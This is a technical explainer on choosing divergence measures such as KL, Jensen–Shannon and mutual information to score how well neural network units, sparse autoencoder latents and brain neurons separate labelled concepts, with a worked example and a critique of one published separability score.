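# Choosing a divergence measure to score how well internal units separate concepts

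## What a separability score compares

A separability score measures how differently one internal quantity of a neural network or brain behaves depending on whether the input has some property. Researchers use such scores to support claims like "this neuron is about sports" or "this direction in the model stands for toxicity". The formulas come from information theory (KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and mutual information), optimal transport (Wasserstein distance) and machine learning (the accuracy of small classifiers called probes). All of them start from activations sorted by label, and that sorting determines much of what the score can mean.

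### Units, concepts and a worked example

A unit is any single number read from inside a network or a brain for a given input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word this broadly so that one framework can cover neurons, directions in a network's internal space and the learned features of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). For a direction, the number is the projection of the network's internal state onto it. For a nerve cell, it is usually a firing rate. A concept is a property of inputs for which someone has labels, such as "noun" or "sports news".

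A separability score measures how far apart two distributions of a unit's activation are. The first is the conditional distribution given the concept, which is the share of inputs containing the concept that produce each activation value. The second is defined the same way for the inputs without the concept, called the contrast set. The base rate is the share of all inputs that contain the concept.

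An invented unit with only three possible activations is small enough to score by hand under every measure:

| Activation | 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Concept absent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose the concept is sports news, and the unit is inactive on half of sports stories and active on a tenth of other stories. An activation of 10 is rare even for sports stories and never occurs for others. Such rare, extreme values make up the unit's tail. The table doesn't show the base rate, which is the share of stories that are about sports. Its two rows would be the same whether that share were a half or one in a thousand.

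### Three fields with the same question

Neuroscientists ask which stimulus drives a cell. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record single neurons. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one such neuron that fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Neuroscientists call a neuron a concept cell if it also responds to the person's written name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for these cells by showing each patient 100 to 150 pictures, choosing up to twelve that drew a response, and testing again later. Of the 1,415 units they tracked, 339 responded to at least one picture. They removed 25 that responded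 to more than one, and 86 of the remaining 314 also responded to the written name.

Disentanglement researchers ask a similar question about networks that compress an image or a sound into a short list of numbers, called a code. They want each number to represent one factor of variation, such as colour or shape. They first judged this by eye, then developed many metrics, often published alongside a new training method. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) complain that it is often unclear what these metrics quantify. They separate three properties: modularity (each part of the code responds to only one factor), compactness (as few numbers as possible represent a factor) and explicitness (the factor can be recovered from the code). A high separability score for one unit and one concept does not establish modularity, since the same unit may separate other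 concepts just as well.

In interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, units often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such polysemantic neuron in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features occur at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these features again. It is a second network that multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. This produces a long list of latents, from which the SAE rebuilds the original activations. Training penalises both the rebuilding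 error and the total activity of the latents, so only a few are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in their main run and into as many as 131,072 in others. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes SAEs as the dominant tool against polysemanticity.

Whether a latent represents a single concept has to be checked empirically, unit by unit, because single-concept and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. One crude check is to count the units that concepts share. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and found that about 38% were common to all four in the original model, against about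 18% in an SAE with some 16,000 latents. But they criticize this count because a unit may respond to both nouns and verbs at clearly different strengths, in which case its activation does distinguish the two. Detecting this requires the full distribution of activations for each concept, so they base their score on those distributions.

### What to set the concept against

The simplest design compares one concept with all the others. Neuroscientists often apply it in two steps. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* first required a cell's firing to differ across a set of 54 to 64 images, then required its firing to its best image to exceed its firing to all the others. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* is stricter about uniqueness. It requires a cell to respond to exactly one picture, and to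 fire more to that picture than to the rest by a set effect size.

Grouping all the non-sports stories together can hide which topics a unit responds to. Suppose the non-sports stories fall into ten topics of equal size, and the example unit is 1 on every weather story and 0 on the other nine topics. The contrast distribution is then 0.9 at zero and 0.1 at one, just as in the table. So the table is compatible with a unit that fires on all weather stories and only half of the sports stories. That would hardly be a sports unit, but a score that compares sports with the rest can't distinguish it from a unit that fires on a tenth of the stories in each non-sports topic.

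Comparing concepts in pairs would expose the weather stories. Pairs have the opposite weakness, because each compares a concept with only one other. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), for instance, contrasts biographies of surgeons with biographies of nurses. A direction that separates them perfectly may treat dentists and surgeons alike, or may respond to something that has little to do with medicine.

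The remaining option is to compare many concepts at once and report a single number. Fereidouni and colleagues do this for up to 14 topics, measuring how far the topic distributions spread around their common average. This uses all the labels but does not show which concept stands out. The score can be similar whether one topic is far from thirteen identical ones or all fourteen differ slightly from each other.

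Any comparison that averages over concepts also needs weights. Fereidouni and colleagues give each of *k* concepts the weight 1/*k*, however common it is. The alternative is to weight each concept by its natural frequency. If sports and non-sports stories count equally, 80% of the example unit's activations of 1 come from sports stories. If they are weighted by natural frequency and one story in a hundred is about sports, about 4% do. Equal weights are suitable for testing whether the unit responds differently to two kinds of input, but interpreting an activation in ordinary traffic is better done with natural weights.

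A latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied shows how large the gap can get. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (the words and word pieces into which a language model divides text) and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Some arithmetic on those two figures gives a latent that fires roughly 3,300 times as often on Arabic tokens as on others. With equal weights, then, over 99.9% of its activations would be Arabic. The 19% of activity on other text comes from the sheer mass of other text. (Different scores react to the base rate in different ways, a matter for a later section.)

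No weighting can fix a contrast set that lacks the inputs needed to tell concepts apart. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron for pets tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Without the cat, the concept "dog" would perfectly separate the images that activate the neuron from those that don't. The Aniston neuron had a similar complication. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that it also responded to an image of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt. The Kudrow response counts against the cell if the concept is "Jennifer Aniston", but for it if the concept is something like "the cast of *Friends*". Missing inputs can also hide selectivity. Niediek and colleagues note that any of their unresponsive cells might have turned out selective if the set had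 included the right picture.

### How to read the activation

Each unit in a language model produces one activation per token. If the concept applies to individual tokens, as "noun" does, each token is an input. If it applies to a whole passage, a step called pooling has to reduce hundreds of activations to one.

Suppose for a moment that the rows of the example table describe single tokens, that a passage has 20 tokens, that at most one of them carries the concept, and that activations on different tokens are independent. Taking the maximum over the passage nearly wipes out the difference in silence: the unit stays at zero throughout in 12% of passages without the concept and 7% of passages with it, where the token-level figures were 90% and 50%. The tail survives untouched, since a 10 still appears in a tenth of the concept passages and in no others. Taking the mean dilutes everything,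 to an average of 0.165 with the concept against 0.1 without. Reading only the last token shows nothing at all, unless the concept happens to sit there. (Real models soften this last result, because they carry information forward from earlier tokens to later ones.)

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules across 17 concepts and three language models. It scored each rule by the ROC area of a probe trained on the pooled activations, which is the probability that the probe gives a random concept passage a higher value than a random contrast passage, with ties counted as half. Reading the last token, a common default, gave 0.764 on average, and the best rule gave 0.780. These averages include concepts that every rule detects almost perfectly. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. These results are for probes that combine a whole layer. Reading only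 the last token may well reduce the score of a single sparse latent more, because no other unit can supply the signal when that latent is inactive there.

Pooling also affects whether the activation tracks how much of a concept a text contains. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports a test on artificial ten-sentence paragraphs that varied in how many sentences were about the concept. The rank correlation between that number and the score ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for a probe on mean-pooled activations, and from 0.61 to 0.89 for the study's primary probe.

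SAE latents have zero activation on most inputs, and researchers handle these zeros in at least three ways. Some keep every activation. Others reduce activations to on and off. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, because they regard a latent that signals different concepts by different strengths as insufficiently disentangled. Fereidouni and colleagues want to credit such a latent, so the two groups disagree about what a good unit is, and this affects their scores before they apply any formula. A third practice is to drop the zeros. The purity scores in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measure what share of the inputs that activate a latent belongs to the most frequent class.

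Each treatment turns the example unit into a different object:

| Treatment | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| All values kept | 0.5 at 0, 0.4 at 1, 0.1 at 10 | 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 1 |
| On or off | active on 0.5 | active on 0.1 |
| Zeros dropped | 0.8 at 1, 0.2 at 10 | all at 1 |

Reducing activations to on or off discards how strongly the unit fires. This matters for the Arabic-script latent, because the share of Arabic among its active tokens rises from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when its activation exceeds 5. Dropping the zeros hides that the unit fires five times as often on sports as on anything else. It also removes any penalty for a label that is too broad. In the pets example, every image that activates the neuron shows a pet, and therefore an animal, so "pet" and "animal" score equally well unless the comparison includes images that don't activate it, such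 as the bear.

Latents that rarely fire need a separate rule. Fereidouni and colleagues set the score to its maximum of 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. As written, this rule gives a perfect score to a latent that fired only once. But in their experiments on removing concepts from the model, they excluded latents active on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs.

### Labels that travel together

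A unit can separate a concept without responding to it. Suppose the example unit responds only to length: 0 for short stories, 1 for medium ones and 10 for very long ones. Suppose also that 50% of the sports stories in the collection are short, 40% medium and 10% very long, while 90% of the other stories are short and 10% medium. The unit then has exactly the two distributions in the table, so any score computed from them is the same as for a true sports unit. Telling the two units apart requires a different comparison, such as sports stories against other stories of equal length, where the length unit's values no longer differ.

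Klein states the problem for scores that rank inputs. Let *T* be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be 1 when some nuisance property is present and 0 otherwise. One unit has activation *T*, and a second has activation *T* + α*N*, where α lies between 0 and 1. In the second unit, concept inputs score at least 1 and contrast inputs score at most α. Both units therefore rank every concept input above every contrast input and have a ROC area of 1, but only the second unit's activation changes when the nuisance property changes and the concept does not.

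This also happens in trained models. Klein fitted many probes to two language models on data where the nuisance matched the concept in 90% of cases, then rewrote test texts so that only the nuisance changed. In restaurant reviews, the concept was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. For one of the models, among probes with statistically equivalent ROC areas, changing only the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. In texts about surgeons and nurses, changing the gender of the person described moved the score by 9% to 42%. The correlation between how well probes detected the concept and how much they relied on the nuisance changed sign from one setting to the next, so better detection did not consistently go with lower reliance.

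The cause was mostly the probes' training data. Writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary product reviews, but probes came to rely on it when the two were correlated in the training sample. With balanced training data, the systematic reliance mostly disappeared, though some remained for the restaurant reviews. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found less of a problem with correlated concepts. Its probes identified concepts consistently when the correlation between pairs in the training data was at most 0.5, and did worse above that. The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because a 90% match in Klein's balanced design is a correlation of 0.8, well above 0.5.

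The usual remedy is to build a contrast set that differs only in the concept. For seven of the concepts in Agarwal's benchmark, the contrast passage is the concept passage rewritten without the relevant markers, and their lengths may differ by at most 25 tokens. Klotz and colleagues generate pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a striped belly and the same bird with a plain one. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes datasets designed so that sentence structure does not reveal the label, but notes that subtler patterns may still reveal it.

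Another remedy is to cross the properties. Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, showed patients 54 images, one for every combination of six categories (animals and fruits among them) and nine shapes. Of 237 recording sites in the visual cortex, 16% were selective for shape alone, only 3% were selective for category alone, and another 48% responded to particular combinations. If the only stimuli had been round fruits and elongated animals, many of the shape sites would have appeared selective for category. A group of units can still carry information that hardly any single unit isolates. A classifier using many sites together could recover the category, and in a control it did so for shapes absent from its training data.

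Some correlations are part of the world, and a contrast set can remove them only by becoming unnatural. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that, because bananas are mostly yellow, even a perfect shape unit will carry information about colour. Under their test, the unit should give no further information about colour once the shape is known. The length-only unit fails that test for sports news because its activation still varies with length among sports stories.

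### Detection, description and intervention

People may compute a separability score to learn how well a unit's activation detects a concept. A detector that fires when the example unit reaches 10 gives no false positives but finds only one sports story in ten. One that fires at any activity finds half of them but also fires on a tenth of everything else. For detection, it is acceptable for the unit to respond to a correlated property instead of the concept itself, as long as the correlation holds wherever the detector is used.

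Describing a unit requires more than showing that it separates a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues say an explanation should be a human-readable approximation of the function from inputs to the unit's activation, so it has to cover both the inputs that activate the unit and those that do not. Bricken and colleagues check these separately, as specificity (when the latent is active, the concept is usually there) and sensitivity (when the concept is there, the latent is usually active). Their Arabic latent is specific at high activations but misses, for example, the Arabic prefix for "the", which activates a different latent. "Sports news" is at best half a description of the example unit, because readers can't tell from the label which half of the sports stories fail to activate it, and the label would be false for a unit that responds only to length.

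The third use is to predict whether switching the unit off or turning it up will change the model's treatment of the concept and nothing else. The conditional distributions contain no direct evidence of this, because they record what goes into the unit but not what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could reflect structure in the training data without affecting the network's behavior, so they set the Arabic latent to zero and confirmed that the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. Agarwal found that directions which detect a concept well often do little to make a model produce more of it.

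Fereidouni and colleagues offer the most favourable evidence. Their separability score correlated at 0.77 with how selectively partial suppression removed a concept, and at 0.66 when they silenced the relevant units completely. But each score is an average over a whole layer, and the data points mix original models with SAEs, which differ in many ways besides separability. The correlation makes it plausible that more separable layers are easier to edit cleanly, but it is not enough to predict the effect of editing a single high-scoring unit.

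## KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and mutual information

Sorting activations by label gives two lists of probabilities. For the example unit, *P* is the list for sports stories (0.5 at an activation of 0, 0.4 at 1 and 0.1 at 10) and *Q* is the list for all other stories (0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 1 and 0 at 10). KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and mutual information all compare these lists by averaging the logarithms of probability ratios. With base-2 logarithms, the results are in bits.

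### KL divergence

An activation of 1 is four times as likely on a sports story as on any other story, so it is evidence for sports. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio puts a size on that evidence, here 2 bits. An activation of 0 is evidence against sports, at log₂(0.5/0.9) = −0.85 bits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *P* to *Q* is the average evidence per input when the concept is present:

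KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

Here *x* runs over the possible activations. For continuous activations, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For the example unit, the KL divergence from present to absent is infinite. Activations of 0 and 1 contribute −0.42 and 0.80 bits, but an activation of 10 never occurs on other stories, so the third term divides by zero. Infinity makes some sense here, because an activation of 10, which occurs on one sports story in ten, proves that the story is about sports, and no finite number of bits amounts to proof. But it makes the divergence useless as a score, because every unit with some activation exclusive to the concept gets the same infinite value, whether that activation occurs on a tenth of sports stories or on one in a million.

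The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small number, called a floor. A floor of 0.001 gives the example unit about 1.04 bits, and a floor of 0.000001 gives 2.04. Each further division by ten adds another 0.33 bits, without limit, and the data can't show which floor is correct. The choice of floor can change which of two units ranks higher. A second unit that is active, always at 1, on 80% of sports stories and 10% of others has a KL of 1.97 bits with no floor needed. That is almost twice the example unit's score under the larger floor, but slightly less than its score under the smaller one.

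KL is also asymmetric. For the example unit, the divergence from absent to present, KL(*Q*‖*P*), is only 0.56 bits. It is finite because both activations that occur on other stories, 0 and 1, also occur on sports stories, so no activation rules out sports. A unit's "KL divergence" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states the direction. Adding the two directions gives a symmetric score, but the sum is still infinite for the example unit.

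### Comparing each distribution with the mixture

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the division by zero. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, which for the example unit is 0.7 at 0, 0.25 at 1 and 0.05 at 10:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

*M* is the equal mixture of *P* and *Q*, so neither *P*(*x*) nor *Q*(*x*) can be more than twice *M*(*x*). Each activation therefore contributes at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of evidence, so the average cannot exceed 1 bit and no floor is necessary. For the example unit, the two KL terms are 0.129 and 0.194 bits, and their average is 0.161 bits.

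Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced the family of measures that includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and stressed that they can be used even when one distribution has zeros where the other does not. Lin also proved bounds relating these measures to classification error. For two equally weighted concepts, the best possible classifier that reads the unit misclassifies at most (1 − JS)/2 of the inputs, which is 42% for the example unit.

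Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, unlike KL, but takes slightly more work to compute. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), a short formula gives the KL from their means and variances. Nielsen (2019) points out that no such formula exists for Jensen–Shannon, because the average of two different bell curves is not a bell curve. Computing Jensen–Shannon for real activations requires integrating numerically or sorting the activations into bins.

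Many papers report the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is a metric, as *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) notes, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Taking the root raises every value between 0 and 1, and raises small values by the largest factor, so a divergence of 0.01 becomes a distance of 0.1. The example unit's divergence of 0.161 is 16% of the largest possible value, but it becomes a distance of 0.40, which may look like moderate separation.

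### The identity with mutual information

Mutual information is based on uncertainty rather than distance. The entropy of a distribution, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the smallest average number of bits that can encode values drawn from it. A label that is present half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and the activation is the average amount by which learning one lowers the entropy of the other.

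This is the same quantity as a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the proof takes one line. Let *Y* be the label and *X* the activation. Let π_y be the share of inputs with label *y*, and let *P_y* be the unit's distribution on those inputs. The joint probability of label *y* and activation *x* is π_y *P_y*(*x*), and the distribution of activations over all inputs is *M*(*x*) = Σ_y π_y *P_y*(*x*). Mutual information averages the logarithm of the joint probability divided by the product of the separate probabilities:

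I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ_y Σₓ π_y *P_y*(*x*) log₂ [π_y *P_y*(*x*) / (π_y *M*(*x*))] = Σ_y π_y KL(*P_y*‖*M*)

The share π_y cancels inside the logarithm, leaving the average KL divergence from each label's distribution to the mixture, weighted by the label's share. With two labels at one half each, this average equals JS(*P*, *Q*). Splitting the logarithm gives a second form, *H*(*M*) − Σ_y π_y *H*(*P_y*), which is the entropy of the mixture minus the weighted average entropy within labels. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) sets out both forms. For the example unit with equal weights, the second form gives 1.076 − 0.915 = 0.161.

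By this identity, the number is the average amount by which seeing the unit's value reduces a reader's uncertainty about whether a story is about sports. In a collection where exactly half of the stories are about sports, that uncertainty is 1 bit before seeing the value and 0.839 bits on average afterward. Choosing equal weights means assuming this even split, whatever the real proportion is. With the weights of a collection in which one story in a hundred is about sports, the same unit has a mutual information of 0.012 bits.

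Two Jensen–Shannon scores are comparable only if their weights match, and researchers choose different weights under the same name. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) uses equal weights to score how well signal can be told from background, with 0 meaning complete overlap and 1 meaning none. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) weights each label by its frequency to measure how separable the labelled subsets of a representation are. *Stochasticity in Ca2+ increase in spines enables robust and sensitive information coding* (2013) sets the weights by assumption. It measures how much information a calcium response carries about the time between two inputs to a neuron, and it gives all intervals the same probability because the natural frequencies vary from experiment to experiment. Repeating the calculation with bell-shaped weights gave qualitatively the same results.

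The weights and the number of labels also determine the maximum score. This maximum is the entropy of the label, because a unit cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there was to begin with. For *k* equally weighted concepts it is log₂ *k* bits, which is 1 bit for two concepts, 2 bits for four and 3.81 bits for fourteen.

### What the measures ignore

None of the three formulas contains the activation values themselves, only their probabilities. If the example unit produced 0, 2 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 1 and ten million, every score above would stay the same. With continuous activations, a smooth invertible rescaling multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio. The calcium study has this as invariance under any transformation of the variables, which is too broad. The transformation has to be invertible. Reducing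 activations to on and off merges 1 and 10 and loses information. Dropping the zeros is not a transformation at all, since it removes inputs. All three treatments of the example unit from the previous section give different results:

| Treatment | KL, present to absent | KL, absent to present | Jensen–Shannon, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values kept | infinite | 0.56 | 0.161 |
| On or off | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.147 |
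| Zeros dropped | infinite | 0.32 | 0.108 |

Scale invariance is useful when comparing units of different kinds. A unit's scale is often arbitrary, because doubling a neuron's output and halving every weight applied to it leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Typical activations of language model neurons and SAE latents can differ by a factor of ten or more, and a score that depended on scale would reflect this difference as well as separability.

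The drawback of Jensen–Shannon divergence is that it saturates. A unit that is always 0 without the concept and always 1 with it scores 1 bit, and so does a unit that jumps from 0 to 1,000. Bell curves never quite reach this limit because their tails overlap, but they approach it quickly as their means move apart. Two bell curves of equal width whose means are four standard deviations apart have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.91 bits and a KL divergence of 11.5 bits. At eight standard deviations, the KL divergence quadruples to 46 bits, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises to just under 1. Once two concepts hardly overlap, Jensen–Shannon divergence can't distinguish a gap that a little noise would close from a much wider one.

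The order of the activations doesn't affect the score either. Suppose a unit is always 1 on sports stories and either 0 or 2 on other stories. It scores a full bit, although no single cutoff separates the two groups and turning the unit up or down wouldn't correspond to "more sports". A unit that is active on everything except sports can also score as high as a sports detector. Calling a unit "the sports neuron" therefore requires checking whether it is more or less active on sports stories, as well as its score.

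### The score of Fereidouni and colleagues

The concept separability score that Fereidouni and colleagues use to compare SAEs with the original model is built on the Jensen–Shannon distance. For one unit and *k* concepts, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate the unit's distribution of activations for each concept.
2. Average the *k* distributions with equal weights to get the mixture.
3. Subtract the average entropy of the *k* distributions from the entropy of the mixture. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between 0 and log₂ *k* bits.
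4. Take the square root and divide it by √(log₂ *k*), so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
5. If all of the unit's activations come from a single concept, set the score to 1 instead.

The layer's score is the average of all its units' scores. For two concepts, √(log₂ *k*) is 1, so the example unit's score equals its distance, 0.40.

The main comparison uses Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, and two SAEs. The smaller SAE has about 16,000 latents, with an average of 116 active at a time, and the larger has about 65,000, with an average of 93 active. The table lists their layer averages. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the score a perfect detector of one concept would get from steps 1 to 4. Such a detector has one distribution of activations on that concept and a second, non-overlapping distribution on all the others.

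| Dataset | Concepts | Original model | SAE, 16,000 | SAE, 65,000 | Perfect one-concept detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.64 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.50 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.46 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 | 0.31 |

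SAEs score higher on every dataset. They also score higher for a second model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where the averages rise from 0.29–0.44 to 0.60–0.72. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that the latents are closer to representing one concept each.

The last column is a problem for that reading because, on DBpedia, the average neuron of the original model already scores higher than a perfect detector of a single topic. Because of the identity with mutual information, the score is the square root of the share of the label's entropy that the unit removes. A detector of one topic among fourteen removes little of it, since thirteen topics remain possible when the detector is silent. It provides 0.37 of the 3.81 bits, a share of 0.098, and so scores 0.31. A unit that fires on exactly seven of the topics provides a full bit and scores 0.51. To score 1, a unit would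 need fourteen separate ranges of activation, one for each topic. That is a strange ideal for a measure of whether units represent single concepts, though it fits the aim of crediting units that signal several concepts by different activation strengths.

In a preprint of the paper, Fereidouni and colleagues examined three units that separate the four news topics well. In all three, a business story about Microsoft and Dell winning a software contract with the US Air Force produced an activation within the range for business but shifted towards the range for science and technology. Five other stories with mixed topics gave the same pattern. They call this polysemantic, so a polysemantic unit can evidently still score highly.

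### How much the automatic 1 could explain

Step 5 fixes the worst of this by giving a latent that fires only on sports stories a score of 1 on AG News instead of 0.64. But if a latent has fired a thousand times on one DBpedia topic and never on any other, a single stray activation on another topic returns it to the formula, and its score drops sharply. It would score the table's 0.31 only if it fired on every example of its topic. If the topics share the 100,000 training examples evenly, this latent fires on about one in seven, and it scores only about 0.10 if the zeros count as activations.

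Whether zeros count as activations greatly affects the score, and Fereidouni and colleagues do not say how they treated them. They appear to have dropped them. If zeros counted, every latent would have activations from every concept, and the rule in step 5 could never apply. The reported layer average would also be too high. With 116 of about 16,000 latents active, each latent is on for 0.7% of inputs on average, assuming one token per input. Even if every latent fired on a single topic, counting zeros would limit the layer average to about 0.09 by the formula alone, but the reported figure is 0.621. Finally, the plotted activations of individual SAE latents start well above zero, at 15 or 40 for example. If this inference is right, the score compares how strongly a latent fires on different concepts when it fires at all, and how often it stays silent has no effect outside step 5.

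Only the SAEs can benefit from the automatic 1. Fereidouni and colleagues remark in their appendix that neurons in the original model are active on all inputs, so none of them can qualify. How much the SAE averages rise depends on how many latents qualify, which the paper and its appendix do not report. Suppose the latents that don't qualify separated the DBpedia topics only as well as the original neurons do, at 0.405. The automatic 1 would then account for the whole improvement if 36% of latents received it in the smaller SAE, which averages 0.621, and 46% in the larger SAE, which averages 0.680. Across the five datasets, the required share runs from 16% (Emotions, smaller SAE) to 54% (AG News, larger SAE).

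Some latents probably do respond to a single topic and deserve a high score. Others may qualify only because they rarely fire. Even a latent that fires on two unrelated inputs has about a one in fourteen chance of qualifying on DBpedia. The average latent fires on hundreds of the 100,000 training examples, but activity can vary widely between latents. If some fire on nearly every input, many others must hardly ever fire.

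The effect of sparsity is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Fereidouni and colleagues also tested SAEs of the same two sizes with more latents active at a time, and the sparser SAE scored higher in every comparison. On DBpedia, the smaller SAE scored 0.543 with 285 active latents and 0.621 with 116. Sparser latents may be purer, as Fereidouni and colleagues conclude, or they may fire too rarely to be seen firing on a second topic. Scores estimated from few activations also tend to be too high. Some of the advantage is probably real, since removing concepts also worked better in SAEs with most methods, and those experiments excluded rarely active latents.

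So the rule could account for anything from a little of the reported gain to all of it. The code is public, and knowing the share of latents that receive the automatic 1 and the layer average without those latents would narrow this range.

### The place-cell index is a KL divergence

Neuroscientists have long used a score that seems to have little to do with any of this. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a certain part of its surroundings. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, proposed a simple formula for how much such a cell reveals about location. Divide the floor into bins. Let *p_i* be the share of time the animal spends in bin *i*, λ_i the cell's mean firing rate there, and λ its overall mean rate. The information per spike is

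Σ_i *p_i* (λ_i/λ) log₂ (λ_i/λ)

Multiplying by λ gives information per second. Suppose a cell fires at a constant rate on the left half of a platform and never on the right, and a rat spends half its time on each side. Someone who can't see the rat but hears a spike learns which half it is in, so each spike gives 1 bit. A cell that fires only in one quarter of the platform gives 2 bits per spike.

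The index is the KL divergence of *q*, the distribution of spikes across bins, from *p*, the distribution of the rat's time across them. The share of spikes that occur in bin *i* is *q_i* = *p_i* λ_i/λ, the share of time spent there multiplied by the relative firing rate. Substituting *q_i*/*p_i* for λ_i/λ turns the formula into Σ_i *q_i* log₂ (*q_i*/*p_i*), which is KL(*q*‖*p*).

Work on vision uses the same quantity. *The equivalence of information-theoretic and likelihood-based methods for neural dimensionality reduction* (2013) describes single-spike information as the KL divergence between the distribution of stimuli that precede a spike and the distribution of all stimuli shown. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* uses this information to search for the direction in stimulus space most informative about a neuron's spikes.

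Skaggs and colleagues derived their formula from mutual information. In a short time Δ*t*, a cell fires either once or not at all, and it fires with probability λ_iΔ*t* in bin *i*. Firing contributes Δ*t* Σ_i *p_i* λ_i log₂(λ_i/λ) to the mutual information between spike and location. The contributions from silence are, to a first approximation, proportional to λ − λ_i and average to zero over the floor. Dividing the firing contribution by Δ*t* gives the rate in bits per second. This rate holds only for short times. A cell that conveys 5 bits per second conveys very nearly 0.1 bits in 20 milliseconds but less than 5 bits in a full second, because later spikes partly repeat information from earlier ones.

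In recordings by Skaggs and colleagues of a rat foraging in a small cylinder, one cell conveyed 1.82 bits per spike about location, 0.37 about head direction and 0.02 about running speed. Location and direction together gave 1.92 bits, and the increase over location alone was within the margin of error, so the cell's apparent response to direction was mostly a by-product of location. Comparing a joint score with a single one is an easy test for correlated concepts, and it would work just as well with labels on text.

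The index is still used, for instance in *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of aged mice with a genetic modification. It is appealing partly because it requires only the average firing rate at each location, whereas mutual information requires the full distribution of rates, as Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) explain in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*.

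It also avoids the infinite values that KL between conditional distributions can take. A cell can't fire in a place where the animal has never been, so *p_i* is never zero where *q_i* is positive. Some researchers add a small constant anyway, and *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex* adds 10⁻¹⁰ to both the numerator and the denominator inside the logarithm. This is harmless there, because the constant noticeably changes the logarithm only in bins with almost no firing, where the logarithm is multiplied by a rate near zero. If the same constant were used as a floor for the example unit's KL from present to absent, the score would be 3.37 bits, nearly all of it due to the choice of constant.

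The formula is not specific to places, as Skaggs and colleagues emphasized, so labels can replace spatial bins. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent, 81% of active tokens are Arabic, compared with 0.13% of all tokens, which gives an index of about 7.1 bits per active token.

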